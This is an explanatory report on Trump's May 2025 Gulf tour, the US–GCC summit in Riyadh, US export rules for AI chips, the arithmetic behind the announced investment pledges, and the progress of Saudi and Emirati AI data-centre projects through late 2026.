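# Trump's May 2025 Gulf tour, the US–GCC summit in Riyadh and the AI deals announced on it

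## The visit, the summit and the export rules behind them

From 13 to 16 May 2025, Donald Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the first major foreign tour of his second term as US president. The White House announced more than $2 trillion in pledges and deals during the trip. Artificial intelligence (AI) was prominent among them, with US companies announcing sales of AI chips and data-centre projects in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Exports of advanced chips to either country required a US government permit. On the day Trump landed in Riyadh, the US Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing a rule that would have capped such exports.

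### The itinerary

Trump spent 13 May in Riyadh, where he had lunch with Saudi officials and US executives and later addressed the Saudi–US Investment Forum. In his *Remarks at the Saudi-United States Investment Forum in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia* (2025), he acknowledged being introduced by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's de facto ruler. The next morning he met Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, at the Ritz-Carlton before joining the Gulf leaders for their summit. Viser (2025) told the travelling press in *Pool Reports* to expect a full day in Riyadh and then in Doha, the Qatari capital. On 15 May Trump flew to Abu Dhabi, where the hosts announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus.

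The Hill's *Here are the big business leaders at Trump-Saudi meeting* reproduces the White House's list of 32 guests for the Riyadh lunch. The technology executives on it include Sam Altman of OpenAI; Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia; Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX; Andy Jassy of Amazon; Ruth Porat of Google; Arvind Krishna of IBM; and Alex Karp of Palantir. Most of the others ran banks, investment firms, oil-service companies or aerospace manufacturers. The list also includes Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but a member of his staff said the same day that he was not in Riyadh.

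### The summit with the Gulf Cooperation Council

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a bloc of six Arab monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They founded it in 1981 to cooperate on trade and security, and each has kept its own foreign policy. In *Trump summit in Riyadh indicates a fresh start for GCC-US partnership*, Aluwaisheg, a senior GCC official writing in a personal capacity, counts the 14 May meeting as the fifth between GCC and US heads of state since May 2015. Between summits, he writes, ministers and specialists meet on subjects such as maritime security, air defence, cyber threats, arms purchases, nuclear cooperation and trade, but he does not list AI.

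The GCC's secretary general, Jasem Albudaiwi, did not mention AI explicitly in his summit speech (Gulf Cooperation Council, 2025), though he referred to American capital in the Gulf's "technology, energy and infrastructure sectors". He put trade between the United States and the GCC at more than $120 billion in 2024 and Gulf investment in the United States at "trillions of US Dollars", and said that ten working groups oversee the relationship. He also spoke about the war in Gaza, called for an independent Palestinian state and thanked Trump for lifting sanctions on Syria. The National put the Palestinian question in its headline, *Palestinian state central to prosperity in Middle East, GCC leaders tell Trump* (2025).

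Trump spoke for about eleven minutes. He offered Iran a deal if it stopped sponsoring armed groups and pursuing nuclear weapons, and he urged other states to enforce US sanctions until then. He also covered the American air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, the hostages in Gaza, relations with Syria and Lebanon, and his hope that more countries would join the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which the UAE and Bahrain recognised Israel. Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Addresses a GCC Leaders' Meeting in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia* (2025), contains no mention of AI, chips or data centres. It begins after Trump had started speaking, but the subject index of the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a Gulf Cooperation Council Leaders Meeting in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia* (2025), also has no entry for AI or technology.

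One delegate, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, did raise the subject. He spoke of achievements in "emerging fields, including artificial intelligence", alongside space exploration and civil nuclear power, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi leads UAE delegation to Gulf-US Summit*. He presented these as results of cooperation between the United States and the GCC as a whole. The leaders may have said more in private, since Trump mentioned spending some time with them just beforehand. But the outcome Aluwaisheg reported was a shared determination to work on security, economic integration and regional stability, not an agreement on chips.

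The United States and the UAE announced their agreement on chips a day later. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) says the two countries unveiled it during Trump's state visit to Abu Dhabi. A Commerce Department rule published in the Federal Register in July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, also refers to a May 2025 technology deal between the two countries, and grants the resulting privileges to the UAE government and to approved companies there. In Saudi Arabia, the AI announcements centred on Humain, a new company under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The GCC was not a party to any of these deals, despite the Abu Dhabi crown prince's language about the bloc. US export law gave it no obvious way to be one, because the law sorts destinations by country and buyers by name.

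### What each side wanted

The Gulf states had money to invest, mostly in sovereign wealth funds, as well as abundant energy and empty land. Their governments wanted an industry that would outlast oil, but they could not make AI chips themselves. Nvidia designs the leading chips in California and has them manufactured mainly in Taiwan. US export rules apply to these chips wherever they are made, because they are made using American technology.

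Washington wanted Gulf investment in the United States, and it wanted the Gulf's data centres to run on American rather than Chinese equipment. The Biden administration had shared the second aim, writing in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) of making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The two administrations differed over how many chips a country such as the UAE should be able to buy, and on what conditions. The UAE agreement was meant to serve both American and Emirati interests. Al Otaiba speaks of "dual investments", including a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

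### Chips, data centres and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that performs the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers. To train it, thousands of chips work together for weeks, adjusting those numbers until the model's output improves. Using the model also requires chips, because each answer involves a new round of calculations with those numbers. The most advanced chip in the May 2025 deals was Nvidia's GB300.

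A data centre is the building that houses the chips, along with their network, cooling and power supply. Developers state its size in megawatts (MW) because electricity limits how many chips it can hold. The power connection stays in place when operators replace the chips every few years. A chip of the GB300's generation needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, which is about as much as a kettle running continuously. One megawatt therefore supports about 500 chips, 200 MW about 100,000, and a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, about half a million. Announcements give a site's capacity, so a site announced at one gigawatt may have far fewer chips running, or none.

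### The licence requirement for the Gulf

An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, sets out the legal basis in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Congress gave the president power over exports of sensitive technology and directed him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides on licence applications. The seller normally applies, naming the goods, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Passing an exported chip on to another country, or to another owner in the same country, can also require BIS's permission if the chip is controlled.

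BIS first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to destinations in the existing country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also on certain lists of close partners. The change took effect on 17 November 2023. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE was in D:4, a group BIS had drawn up to control missile technology. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists all six GCC states among the destinations that needed licences under the new rule.

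BIS included the Gulf countries because of concern about diversion, not missiles. Diversion means that a chip sold to an approved buyer ends up with one BIS would have refused. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains that the rule covered countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China, and gives the UAE as its example. The rule was still much milder on the Gulf than on China. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to a Gulf buyer, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country, and a presumption of denial to China. The rule also set no limit on how many chips a Gulf country could import.

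### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration added a ceiling in its last week. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world and then set out who could have how many. The White House gave the quantities in "advanced GPUs", by which it meant the leading chips of that moment:

| Buyer or order | Limit |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | None |
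| Small orders, up to about 1,700 GPUs | No licence needed; not counted towards a country's cap |
| Any other country that is not a country of concern | 50,000 GPUs |
| The same country, after an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and technology security | 100,000 GPUs |
| A trusted company from such a country ("National Verified End User") | 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| A trusted company from the US or a close ally ("Universal Verified End User") | 7% of its global AI computing capacity, in countries around the world |

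None of the Gulf states was among the 18. A Gulf company could still apply for trusted status and, if approved, its chips would not count against its country's cap, as BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The company had to satisfy BIS about its ownership, staff, supply chain and cybersecurity. American cloud companies with universal status could build in the Gulf without using any of the national allowance.

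These limits were tight compared with the plans that followed in May. At two kilowatts each, 50,000 chips would use 100 MW, half of the first stage planned for Abu Dhabi. The real figure would have been lower because BIS measured the caps in processing performance, so each newer, faster chip would have used up more of the allowance. Even a Gulf state with a government agreement and one trusted national company would have reached only 420,000 chips, or about 840 MW by the same generous estimate, compared with 5,000 MW for the whole Abu Dhabi campus. This suggests that a project of that size would have depended on American ownership or on a later decision to raise the limits. The rule would not necessarily have stopped the campus, since construction will take years, BIS had not yet fixed allocations for later years, and American companies could have owned many of the chips.

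### The withdrawal of 13 May

Companies had until 15 May 2025, the day of the announcement in Abu Dhabi, to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which objected that the rule would burden companies and that it insulted dozens of friendly countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and BIS promised a replacement. The same day, BIS warned industry about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, and issued advice on preventing diversion.

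The rule remained law for a time, although BIS acted as though it were gone. An agency cannot rescind a regulation with a press release, and in May 2026 GAO found that Commerce had still not taken the steps needed to rescind this one. GAO also concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The announcement removed a licence requirement that was about to begin for buyers in most of the world, but for the Gulf it removed only the caps. The earlier licence requirement, from November 2023, stayed in force, although BIS did not spell this out on 13 May. A year later, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a requirement older than the Diffusion Rule still applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register states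 that BIS had gone on enforcing the licence requirement for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 since May 2025. The UAE was in D:4 throughout that period.

So when Gulf and American companies announced their chip deals that week, the sellers still had to apply to BIS. The Diffusion Rule would have set out each Gulf country's allowance and the conditions for raising it. Without the rule, the Trump administration could negotiate quantities country by country and company by company. That made larger sales possible but left the buyers more dependent on the administration's goodwill.

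The formal repeal came eighteen months later. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored the earlier licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule rescinded the Diffusion Rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). By then the UAE had left D:4 and obtained its own terms. Saudi Arabia had no such exemption from the July rule.

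## The investment pledges and how the totals were reached

The White House published a fact sheet for each stop on the tour, with headline totals of $600 billion for Saudi Arabia, $1.2 trillion for Qatar and $200 billion for the UAE. Only a small part of the listed deals was clearly Gulf investment in the United States. The lists also include aircraft orders, arms sales, engineering work in the Gulf, spending by American companies and a statement of intent. The deals with a stated value come to about $605 billion, less than a third of the "over $2 trillion" the White House claimed for the tour. It called each list "just a few" of the deals, so the rest of the total may include real agreements, but it did not itemise them.

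### Saudi Arabia: $600 billion

Saudi Arabia's pledge of $600 billion over four years predated the trip. AGBI (2025) had discussed it in March, and the crown prince "reiterated" it in Riyadh, according to BBC's *Did Trump really strike Gulf deals worth $2tn?*. Fortune (2025) reported that both leaders spoke of $1 trillion that same day, while signs at the investment forum showed a total of over $300 billion in deals.

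The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* gives values for these deals:

| Listed deal | $ billion | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| DataVolt: AI data centres and energy in the US | 20 | Saudi investment in the US |
| Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber: technology | 80 | Company spending in both countries |
| Hill International, Jacobs, Parsons and AECOM: Saudi building projects | 2 | Purchase of US services |
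| GE Vernova: gas turbines and energy equipment | 14.2 | Purchase of US goods |
| Boeing: aircraft for the Saudi lessor AviLease | 4.8 | Purchase of US goods |
| Shamekh IV Solutions: medical fluids, including a plant in Michigan | 5.8 | Investment, at least partly in the US |
| Three funds for energy, aerospace and defence, and sport | 14 | Investment, with an emphasis on the US |
| Military equipment and services | 142 | Arms sales |
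| **Sum** | **282.8** | |

Arms account for half of the sum, and investment in the United States for about $40 billion. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, appears twice. If its $20 billion is also part of the $80 billion, the sum falls to $262.8 billion. The White House did not divide the $80 billion among the six companies or between the two countries. Any money Google or Oracle spends in Saudi Arabia is American investment there, whereas the headline pledge was for Saudi investment in the United States.

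The White House described the arms package as sales "that we intend to complete". Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025) noted that the package was worth nearly twice the kingdom's defence budget for 2025, so the purchases would have to stretch over many years. Trump had announced about $110 billion of arms sales on a visit to Riyadh in his first term. By 2018 the two countries had initiated only $14.5 billion of them, according to the Reuters journalists Magid, Saini and Mills.

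### Qatar: $1.2 trillion

Qatar has the smallest economy of the three countries but had the largest headline figure. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $1.2 Trillion Economic Commitment in Qatar* (2025), Trump signed an agreement to "generate an economic exchange worth at least $1.2 trillion" and announced deals worth more than $243.5 billion.

Although the White House again called its list "just a few" of the deals, the items add up to exactly $243.5 billion:

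- $96 billion for Boeing aircraft with GE Aerospace engines, ordered by Qatar Airways
- $97 billion and $8.5 billion for projects by the engineering companies Parsons and McDermott
- $3 billion for military drones and a system to shoot drones down
- $1 billion for quantum computing
- $38 billion under a statement of intent on defence

Some of these deals were less firm or less new than the total suggests. The White House put the aircraft order at "up to 210" planes, but Magid and colleagues counted 160. The White House described McDermott's projects as already active and said Parsons had already won its 30 projects. It did not explain whether the $97 billion was Parsons' fees or the full cost of the projects. The statement of intent covers "potential investments", including contributions to the cost of Al Udeid, the US air base in Qatar. The only investment in advanced technology is a joint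 venture between the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and Qatar's Al Rabban Capital, in which Qatar would invest up to $1 billion. The list does not include AI chips or data centres.

If the $243.5 billion forms part of the $1.2 trillion, the White House left more than $950 billion unexplained. Trade between the United States and Qatar came to $5.64 billion in 2024, and at that rate, reaching $1.2 trillion would take more than 200 years. The $1.2 trillion is also more than five times Qatar's annual economic output of just over $200 billion. An "economic exchange" could include trade in both directions as well as investment, and the White House set no deadline for it. A Qatari official told Magid and colleagues that the country's sovereign wealth fund had pledged to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, but that the pledge did not yet include anything concrete. Even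 with that pledge added to the listed deals, about $456 billion remains unexplained.

### The UAE: $200 billion in May and $1.4 trillion in March

The UAE made two separate announcements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* covers the smaller and newer one. The document gives values for three of the deals: $14.5 billion for Boeing aircraft ordered by Etihad Airways, $4 billion for an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma, and $60 billion for oil and gas production by the Abu Dhabi state oil company ADNOC with three American companies. These total $78.5 billion.

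The list gives a much larger figure, $181 billion, for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. This is a forecast of how much a programme to speed up the use of cloud computing would add to the UAE's digital economy by 2033. Neither Amazon nor the UAE promised to spend it. The list adds up to $259.5 billion with the forecast included, but without it the White House would need more than $120 billion of unlisted deals to reach its total. The White House did not say whether it counted the forecast.

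The larger announcement came on 21 March 2025, after a visit by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) reported a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework. Holland and Maccioni, in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, found no outline of how the UAE would reach that sum. The Oklahoma smelter appeared to be the only fully new project, and the White House listed it again in May among the $200 billion of new deals. An investment in a Texas gas-export plant had been public since the Biden administration.

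In May the White House linked this older pledge to the new AI agreement, which commits the UAE to match its own data centres with equally large ones in the United States. The pledge averages $140 billion a year. By White House figures, the UAE's stock of direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023.

### From three countries to "over $2 trillion"

The White House reached its total for the tour by adding $600 billion, $1.2 trillion and "over $200 billion". Its later release *Trillions in Great Deals Secured for America Thanks to President Trump* (2025) lists Qatar's $243.5 billion as a fourth item, which brings the sum to $2.24 trillion. This sum counts the Qatari deals twice if they are part of the $1.2 trillion.

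Neither sum includes the UAE's March pledge. Adding it to the first gives $3.4 trillion, the total Tim Callen takes from a White House fact sheet in *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship*. Days after his return, Trump spoke of $5.1 trillion, "probably" rising to $7 trillion. The White House did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked for the sources of his figures.

Sorting the listed deals by kind gives a different picture from the headline totals:

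| $ billion | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | UAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf investment, mainly in the US | 39.8 | – | 4 | 43.8 |
| Orders and contracts for US companies, except arms | 21 | 201.5 | 14.5 | 237 |
| Arms sales | 142 | 3 | – | 145 |
| Spending in both countries or without a clear location | 80 | 1 | 60 | 141 |
| Statement of intent on defence | – | 38 | – | 38 |
| **Sum of listed deals** | **282.8** | **243.5** | **78.5** | **604.8** |
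| **Headline figure** | **600** | **1,200** | **200** | **2,000** |

Orders for aircraft and turbines bring money and work to American companies, but they are payments for exports, not investment in the United States. The lists behind the $2 trillion total include about $44 billion that is clearly for American factories and data centres.

### The judgement at the time

Magid and colleagues counted the specific deals announced on the tour, including some the White House had not listed, and reached a total of about $730 billion. Up to $549 billion of this was in agreements between companies, and the rest was in arms sales to Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Many of the company agreements were memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to do business but usually do not oblige anyone to pay. For example, the Saudi state oil company Aramco announced 34 agreements worth up to $90 billion, but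 most were non-binding and had no stated value. One of its firmer deals, a 20-year purchase of American gas, was already months old.

Justin Alexander of the consultancy Khalij Economics said that "possible spending is counted as actual" and that most of the solid deals would have gone ahead under any president. The Washington Post found at least half a dozen listed deals that companies had announced before Trump took office, according to The Week's *Trump touts ambiguous 'deals' as Middle East trip wraps up*. In his first term, Trump had spoken of $450 billion in deals with Saudi Arabia, but trade and investment between the countries came to less than $300 billion from 2017 to 2020, and even that total includes trade that would have taken place without any deal.

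The White House defended the figures mainly by pointing to the deals' benefits. When Reuters asked how it had calculated the figures, spokeswoman Anna Kelly called the agreements "great news for American companies and workers". The Qatar fact sheet claims that the Boeing order will support 154,000 American jobs a year and "over 1 million" in total, a total that seems to count the same jobs again each year. The Washington Institute, a think tank, viewed the deals more favourably than most economists did. It considered them important to both economies and useful for keeping out Chinese competitors, provided the governments turned the announcements into results.

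The Gulf governments may have cared less about precise totals than about Trump's goodwill. Quilliam, an analyst AGBI interviewed about the $1.4 trillion pledge, read it as a signal that the UAE preferred the United States to China, Russia and India as a strategic partner. If he is right, the pledge had already partly served its purpose when Trump announced it, whether or not the UAE later invested the money.

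### The larger Saudi pledge

Saudi Arabia raised its pledge before there was much evidence that it could meet the first one. When the crown prince visited Washington on 18 November 2025, he increased the commitment from $600 billion to "almost $1 trillion", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership*. The White House announced agreements on nuclear energy, minerals, AI, fighter jets and tanks the same day, but gave no breakdown of the new total.

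Callen, in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective*, considers the sum extremely difficult to reach, even over several years. It equals 80% of Saudi Arabia's annual economic output, about two-thirds of its foreign assets and 40 years of American exports to the kingdom at their current level. It is also roughly the size of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

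The kingdom also had no spare income to invest, since it was running both a budget deficit and a current account deficit. Callen therefore expected Saudi Arabia to finance new commitments by borrowing or selling assets. If it sold American shares, the sale would offset some of the new investment. A higher oil price would help, but Fortune (2025) noted during the tour that Trump also wanted cheap petrol.

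### What the investment data show

Official American statistics record little of the promised investment. One measure is foreign direct investment, which gives the investor a lasting stake and some control, such as ownership of a factory or at least a tenth of a company's voting shares. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026) puts new investment of this kind at $232.2 billion worldwide in 2025. Europe, Asia-Pacific and Canada account for $212 billion, so at most about $20 billion came from the Gulf, Latin America and Africa combined.

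The Treasury tracks purchases of shares and bonds separately. Holdings by Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE rose by $114 billion in the first year of Trump's term, but Callen attributes the whole increase to rising prices, since the three countries sold slightly more than they bought. The monthly data leave out Qatar and investments made through companies in places such as Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands. Callen estimates that the official figures could understate the holdings of the six GCC states by more than $400 billion.

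By contrast, the seven largest Gulf sovereign wealth funds more than doubled their American investments in 2025, to $70 billion, according to figures from the consultancy Global SWF reported in Martin (2026), *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets*. Most of that was PIF's $29 billion share of the purchase of the video-game maker Electronic Arts and $24 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the Electronic Arts purchase had not closed by the end of the year. Global SWF's director said it was unclear how much of the increase was due to Trump and how much to the appeal of sectors such as AI.

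The $70 billion is the best evidence that Gulf governments acted on their promises, but it is far below the pace they pledged. Saudi Arabia's original pledge works out to $150 billion a year, the UAE's to $140 billion and the Qatari fund's to $50 billion. The National (2026) reported that the US-UAE Business Council counted more than $100 billion of investments and deals in the year after Trump's visit. That figure consists of announcements and includes Emirati purchases from American industry.

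### The UAE's "over $1 trillion"

In July 2026, BIS put existing Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion" in the background to its Federal Register rule easing exports to the UAE. It gave no source. The White House had put that investment at $35 billion for 2023.

A surge in new investment cannot explain the difference. Total foreign direct investment in the United States was $5.86 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026). Japanese investors held the most, at $827.1 billion. If the BIS figure were right, the UAE would rank ahead of Japan.

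BIS probably took the figure from the UAE, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs also puts "direct investments" in the United States at more than $1 trillion. *Celebrating the UAE-US partnership*, by the Emirati promotional campaign UAE USA United, instead describes the trillion as an "economic relationship" that includes purchases of American products and services as well as investments. The campaign then adds the $1.4 trillion pledge and calls the $2.4 trillion sum "total UAE investment". Emirati funds also own American shares and bonds, so the UAE's total assets in the country must be well above $35 billion. But those securities are not direct investment, and the recorded holdings of US securities by all six GCC states together came to only $1.3 trillion in June 2025.

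### The Iran war

The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, made the pledges harder to keep. Iran's neighbours lost much of their shipping when the Strait of Hormuz closed. American exports to the GCC had grown by more than 20% in the previous twelve months, but in March to May they were 30% lower than a year earlier. Callen also found that after the war began, Saudi Arabia sold $19 billion of American financial assets and the UAE sold $15 billion.

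Qatar suffered a more lasting loss when an Iranian attack on 18 March damaged Ras Laffan, its main plant for exporting liquefied natural gas. The Middle East Institute warned that capacity could remain lower for years. An official quoted in Telegrafi's *Trouble for Trump* said some Gulf states were reviewing whether the war allowed them to invoke force majeure, a clause that excuses a party from a contract after an extraordinary event. In Saudi Arabia, PIF had told its companies to rely less on state money, according to a finance adviser in Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026).

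By May 2026, the pledges were "in limbo", according to Axios' *The year that shook the Gulf* (2026). But the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said "Our $1.4 trillion commitment is firm" in UAE Preferred's *UAE’s $1.4T US Investment Accelerating, Says Ambassador Al Otaiba*. Callen expected the setback to trade and investment to be temporary, though he thought Gulf governments might keep more capital at home to rebuild. In November 2026, the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Al-Monitor's *Gulf’s $3 trillion US investment drive faces post-midterm Trump reckoning* (2026) described the relationship as on "far shakier ground" than a year earlier, with Democrats looking to challenge the war and investigate the administration that had negotiated the deals.

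## The chip and data-centre projects

Progress on the Gulf's AI projects is easier to check than progress on the investment pledges, because the companies stated their plans in chips and megawatts. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain planned about 1 GW of computing over five years, half with Nvidia chips and half with chips from its rival AMD. In the UAE, the Abu Dhabi company G42 planned a 5 GW campus. By early December 2026, Humain had opened a cloud service that runs on Nvidia chips, but it was unclear how many chips it had received. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi had missed its September target, and none of the partners appeared to have announced that it was running.

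### Humain

On the eve of Trump's visit, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, PIF, set up Humain to lead the kingdom's AI plans. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company and Tareq Amin runs it. Humain buys chips from American companies, installs them in data centres it builds in Saudi Arabia, and rents out the computing power to customers at home and abroad. It also develops AI models, including Allam, which specialises in Arabic. The business needs electricity and paying customers as well as chips.

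### The Saudi deals of May 2025

Humain announced deals with several American suppliers during the visit, and they committed the parties to very different degrees:

| Supplier | Announcement | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 18,000 GB300 chips | Order, subject to a US export licence |
| Nvidia | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with the 18,000 chips | Intention |
| AMD | Up to 500 MW over five years, for about $10 billion | Joint investment plan; a joint venture followed in November 2025 |
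| Amazon Web Services | An "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia, for more than $5 billion | Joint investment plan |
| Qualcomm | Cooperation on data-centre chips | Non-binding memorandum |

Only the 18,000 chips were an order for a definite quantity, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In August 2025 Amin said that Humain was still procuring its chips and that the purchase depended on the US government, as Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported. Saudi regulators had already approved it.

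By November, the Qualcomm memorandum had become a partnership for 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 chips, starting in 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Humain also had a partnership with Groq, an American chip start-up. Buying from several companies made Humain less dependent on Nvidia's supply, but it remained dependent on the US government because all of these suppliers are American.

Some of the Saudi projects did not involve Humain. SemiAnalysis puts Oracle's share of the technology spending announced in Riyadh at $14 billion over ten years, the largest commitment by any American company that planned to fund projects in the kingdom.

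### How many chips fit into a megawatt

Some of the announcements are in chips and others in megawatts, and they can be compared using a rough figure of 2 kilowatts per chip. This figure matches an estimate by Lennart Heim, an AI researcher then at the think tank RAND, that the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could run 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips.

At 2 kW per chip, Humain's first 18,000 chips need 36 MW. The larger Nvidia plan is for 500 MW, about 14 times as much, and would hold some 250,000 chips. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so the first order would fill 250 racks, which would fit in one modest building.

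Humain's expansion plan of October 2026 suggests a higher figure. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) gives the power as 84 megawatts, and the plan reportedly covers about 27,000 chips. That is 3.1 kilowatts a chip, about 50% more than Heim's rate. Newer hardware may explain part of the difference, since each new generation of Nvidia chips has tended to draw more power than the last. Developers also count power differently. Some state only the electricity that reaches the computers, while others include cooling and a reserve.

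At the higher rate, the first 18,000 chips would need 56 MW of power, still only 11% of the Nvidia plan. The rate makes more difference to the Abu Dhabi campus, which would hold about 1.6 million chips instead of 2.5 million.

SiliconANGLE (2025) repeats a Reuters figure of about 100,000 chips for Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus. By the same arithmetic, a full gigawatt would supply 10 kilowatts per chip, far more than a chip of this generation uses. The figure fits the first 200 MW, which would supply about 2 kilowatts per chip.

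### Humain's larger plans of November 2025

Humain raised its targets when the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025. Middle East AI News reported in *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* that Humain and Nvidia planned to install up to 600,000 chips over three years. At 2 kilowatts each, these would need 1.2 GW, more than double the May plan. But the new total includes sites in the United States, and Humain did not say how many chips would go to each country.

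xAI and Amazon said they would use large amounts of the Saudi capacity. AI in Arabia reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would be the main customer of a data centre of at least 500 MW, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. Humain's original Nvidia order was also for 18,000 chips, so the two announcements may describe the same hardware. Amazon would install and operate up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in its AI Zone in Riyadh, which would need about 300 MW.

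AMD, the network-equipment maker Cisco and Humain also agreed to form a joint venture. Its first project is a 100 MW data centre for Luma AI, an American start-up that makes video-generation models. AMD would supply its MI450 chips and Cisco the networking, with construction due to begin in 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. Humain led a $900 million investment round in Luma at the same time, so it was helping to fund the venture's first customer. Luma may well need the computing power, but its contract is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company Humain had not invested in.

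### What Humain had built by December 2026

Humain began building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in 2025 and expected to open them in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW at first. Since then it has announced capacity in small steps. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported an expansion in August. The AMD systems in service are probably still only a fraction of the planned 500 MW, since the joint venture's first stage is 100 MW. In September Humain launched its Nvidia-based cloud for government and business customers. Middle East AI News described the launch as "a small operational slice of a far larger commitment".

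The cloud service implies that Humain has at least some Nvidia chips running, but gives little indication of how many of the first 18,000 have arrived. Official Saudi data provide a rough upper bound. Hancock reports that the kingdom's data centres, including ordinary ones that store files and run websites, had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Nvidia's part of the May 2025 plan alone would more than double that total.

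It is also unclear how far the two large projects of November 2025 have progressed. Amazon had a cloud project in Saudi Arabia ready to launch in 2026, according to Combs, but an ordinary cloud region can open without the 150,000 AI chips planned for Riyadh. Humain added 84 MW to its Nvidia plans in October, including 50 MW for an American customer it did not name. Even if that customer is xAI, 50 MW is a tenth of the capacity xAI and Humain had announced.

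Humain has meanwhile kept planning on a much larger scale. In May 2026 it invited bids for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026). Its stated targets are inconsistent. Hancock gives 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, while Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 3 GW by 2030.

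### The search for outside capital

PIF paid for most of Humain's early growth. With PIF now asking its companies to rely less on the state, Amin began preparing to list Humain's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Humain also sought $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a fund to build data centres. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would make borrowing cheaper. But he thought the timing was difficult because Humain would be asking the public to invest while most of its construction costs were still to come.

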